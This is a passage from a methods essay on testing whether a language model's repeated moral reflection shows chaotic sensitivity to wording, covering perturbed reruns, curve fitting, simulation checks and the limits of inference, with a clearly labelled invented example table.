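These probabilities also show whether the run has a position. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a game in which a model had to secretly choose one of ten options. Its later answers were spread over the ten, since nothing in the transcript recorded a choice. When the experimenters added a sampled choice to the transcript, the model later preferred that option in about 99 percent of cases. Likewise, a run that is undecided on a moral question may form its rating only when the researcher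 asks, and an average rating of 50 may come from equal chances of 10 and 90. She should therefore keep the full set of probabilities, not just the average.

She also has to limit how much the copy thinks before it answers, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Bulut cut two small models' attempts at 89 mathematics problems at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and let four copies continue from each cut, with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. A sudden rise in the success rate at some cut looks like a breakthrough in the reasoning before it, but it may only mean that the remaining work now fits into 1,024 tokens. Some problems that seemed to need a lot of earlier reasoning were solvable from the first 16 tokens once the copies had 4,096 more.

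Bulut therefore compared the copies with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The earlier reasoning counted as essential under his rules in only 1 of the 178 combinations of model and problem. In the moral study, a copy from round 4 that thinks for another thousand tokens before rating the promise has reflected for about six rounds, not four.

Before using any ratings, the researcher should check that copying itself changes nothing. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai rebuilt a committee's state partway through a discussion and ran sixteen unaltered copies to the end. All sixteen reproduced every later message and the final decision.

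### Deciding the analysis in advance

The experimenter writes down the analysis before she sees any results. Bulut did this and recorded the checks that his study failed. He also collected 98 of his 178 combinations after setting the rules, and none produced another case of essential reasoning.

- **Pairs and clusters.** She plots the gap of every pair against length, along with the average, because an average can follow one smooth law while its parts behave differently, as Peña showed. She counts clusters separately at each length by fitting one, two or three bell curves to the ratings from half of the starting points, then checking which number best predicts the other half. She also notes when the texts of each pair first differ.
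- **Window.** She estimates growth only until the spread reaches a fifth of the unrelated-start spread.
- **Uncertainty.** For the bootstrap, she puts the two runs of one small, one medium and one large rewording into a block with the two reruns whose random numbers they share. She resamples these blocks of eight, because their runs are not independent.

Finally, she fits four curves to each group's spread, where D₀ is the spread at the start:

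- exponential, as defined earlier
- logistic, as defined earlier, with its ceiling fixed at the unrelated-start spread
- square-root: D(T) = √(D₀² + cT)
- contracting: D(T) = D∞ + (D₀ − D∞) × k^T, with k between 0 and 1.

The contracting curve can also rise if the spread starts below its final level D∞, as happens when noise competes with a pull toward a centre.

Researchers can fit a single family of curves instead of comparing separate laws. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses one for early case counts in an epidemic, dC/dt = r × C^p, where p = 1 gives exponential growth and p = 0 gives linear growth. If p can also be negative, the family includes the random walk, whose spread grows as √T, at p = −1. The weather model's errors have p = 0.37. An estimate of p with a confidence interval is more informative than the name of the best-fitting curve, since the interval may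 include the values of p for several laws.

Fitting the wrong curve can give a growth rate that is far off. *Parameter estimation and model selection for stochastic differential equations for biological growth* (2023) simulated noisy growth under three laws and fitted each law to every simulated dataset. When the true law was Gompertz with a rate of 0.6, the logistic fit gave a rate of 1.42, though the two laws define the rate differently. When the true law was logistic, a standard score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters picked it in 96 percent of simulations at one low level of noise.

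To compare the curves, she fits them to fifteen blocks, predicts the spread in the other five, and rotates until she has held out every block. She should also fit rounds 1 to 16 and predict round 32, because the curve that does best on short runs can do worse than another on longer ones. This happened in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026), a study of growth in toy systems that discover equations. The stretched exponential, a law that never levels off, did best in 49 percent of the 213 short runs, more than any other law. In all five runs of at least 200 steps, a power law that levels off did best.

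Even if reflection is chaotic, another curve may fit the data better than an exponential one. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* explains that early errors in a chaotic system need not grow exponentially, because the growth rate varies across the system's states.

### Trying the design on known systems

Before she runs the language model, the researcher should test whether this analysis can recognize each process. She can simulate the rules from earlier sections, including the random walk, the pull toward a centre, the two basins, the chaotic rule and the difference that grows before it fades. For each rule, she uses the same number of runs and lengths of reflection as in the real study, adds reading noise of the size she measured in a pilot, and analyses the output as if she did not know which rule produced it. After a thousand repetitions, she can estimate how often the analysis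 identifies each process correctly.

She can find some faults in the design without a computer. Under the chaotic rule, gaps double each round on average. The large perturbation, a gap of 5 points, therefore passes a fifth of a 33-point spread within one round, which is too soon to give a growth rate. A gap of 0.05 points takes seven rounds to get that far, but only three of the doubling lengths fall within those rounds, so she needs readings after every round. The design would also miss growth slower than 0.065 per round, because the spread would double fewer than three times in 32 rounds.

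Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend this kind of check for any study that compares models. They simulated choices from five models of how people choose between two slot machines, fitted all five models to each set of choices, and counted how often each model won the comparison. The simplest model, in which people press buttons at random, won every time it had generated the data. But it also won on some noisy data from other models, so when it won, it was the true source only 54 percent of the time. The most complex model won only 30 percent of the time when it had generated the data, but when it won, it was the true source 97 percent of the time. The 54 and 97 percent figures assume that all five models were equally likely beforehand.

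In the moral study, the chance that a report of chaos is correct depends partly on how plausible chaos was to begin with, so it can differ from the chance that the analysis detects chaos when the runs are chaotic. Suppose the analysis detects 80 percent of chaotic systems and mistakes 10 percent of the others for chaotic. If one system in ten is chaotic, a report of chaos is correct only about 47 percent of the time.

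The simulated data should be as hard to classify as the real data may be. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* describes 20 simulated datasets for each of four models, each with 56 simulated participants, to match the real study, and with noise estimated from the real participants' choices. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* used settings at which the competing models' predictions were very similar, with correlations above 0.9. The moral study could likewise simulate a random walk and an exponential curve that rise by the same factor between rounds 1 and 32.

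A test can also work on the systems its designers had in mind and fail on others. Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, chose the parts of their procedure using one set of systems and then tried it on systems they had held back. Most results were nearly perfect, but the procedure did badly on one random system, a rule driven by noise. With measurement noise at 10 percent of the signal's standard deviation, it classified only 3 of 100 recordings of that system correctly. Their simulated recordings had 10,000 readings, or 1,000 in a harder trial, so the accuracy they report doesn't show how well the procedure would work on runs of 32 rounds.

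Wilson and Collins also warn that a comparison can only find the best of the models it includes. The researcher should simulate the process behind the best-fitting curve and check that it reproduces features of the data she did not fit, such as the number of clusters at round 32.

### From pattern to inference

| Pattern, with its controls | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
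| Perturbed groups spread no more than identical reruns at any length | Any effect of the wording is too small for this design to detect | Different wordings always lead to the same conclusion |
| Gaps grow exponentially with shared draws, each tenfold smaller start adds the same delay, and runs keep moving without settling | Sensitive dependence over the lengths tested, as in chaos | Chaos in the strict sense, or the same behaviour on other questions |
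| Gaps grow as √T with separate draws and stay level with shared draws | Chance choices accumulate | Small differences in wording grow |
| Spread levels off in separate clusters, and both runs of a wording end in the same one | The wording selects the conclusion | Chaos, or a complete list of possible conclusions |
| Perturbed groups and identical reruns both level off at the unrelated-start spread, and runs of the same wording agree no more than others | The starting point no longer helps predict the endpoint | Chaos, because noise alone can do this |
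| All groups draw together, including unrelated starts, and runs still respond to a strong new argument | Convergence from the starts tested | The shared conclusion is correct |
| Spread rises and then falls in both the within-run and the assigned-length curve | The early growth was a transient | No later rise will follow |
| The within-run and assigned-length curves have different shapes | The announced length affects how the model reflects | Either curve is wrong |

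The following spreads, in points, are invented.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Small perturbation | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium perturbation | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Large perturbation | 6 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Unrelated starts | 38 | 34 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 22 |

The large-perturbation curve rises smoothly to the unrelated-start spread, but equal averages can again hide an effect of the wording. Suppose the ratings at round 32 form two clusters, near 30 and near 70, and that for 19 of the 20 large rewordings, both runs end in the same cluster. Chance would give about ten, so the wording would nearly always determine the conclusion.

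The small-perturbation group has stayed at the noise floor, with all its runs near 30. In the medium group, 2 of the 20 rewordings led to 70, and the spread has not changed since round 16. These results count against chaos, under which the smaller perturbations would have reached the same plateau, only later. The original wording seems to lie inside one basin, and only the larger changes push runs over the boundary.

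These numbers can't show whether other starting points would lead to a third cluster. She should also read the large rewordings that led to 70. If most of them make the friend's trust more vivid, they may have given the model a reason to answer differently, in which case the change was less trivial than she intended.

### What a larger budget can't fix

Suppose none of the 200 long runs changes cluster between rounds 16 and 32, which gives 3,200 rounds without a change. Even if the runs were independent, a chance of change of up to about 0.09 percent per round would be compatible with this result at the 95 percent level. At that rate, about a quarter of the runs would change cluster within the next 320 rounds. A longer study with no changes would lower the 0.09 percent limit, but not to zero. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for an objection that first appears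 in the model's reasoning in round 50.

Each extension also takes more computation than the last. If the model rereads its whole transcript in every round, a run of 32 rounds rereads 248,000 tokens, and a run of 64 rounds rereads about a million. Storing intermediate results avoids most of this computation, but the transcript eventually becomes too long for the model to take in. The researcher would then have to shorten it, which would change the process she is studying.

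More runs of the same model can't remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to dismiss promises to the dead as sentimental. Other models would help expose such a bias, and they may well behave differently. Bulut's two models fell into the same broad category on only 42 of his 89 problems. But models trained on similar texts may also share biases. A comparison with people would be limited to much shorter reflection, without copies or shared random draws.
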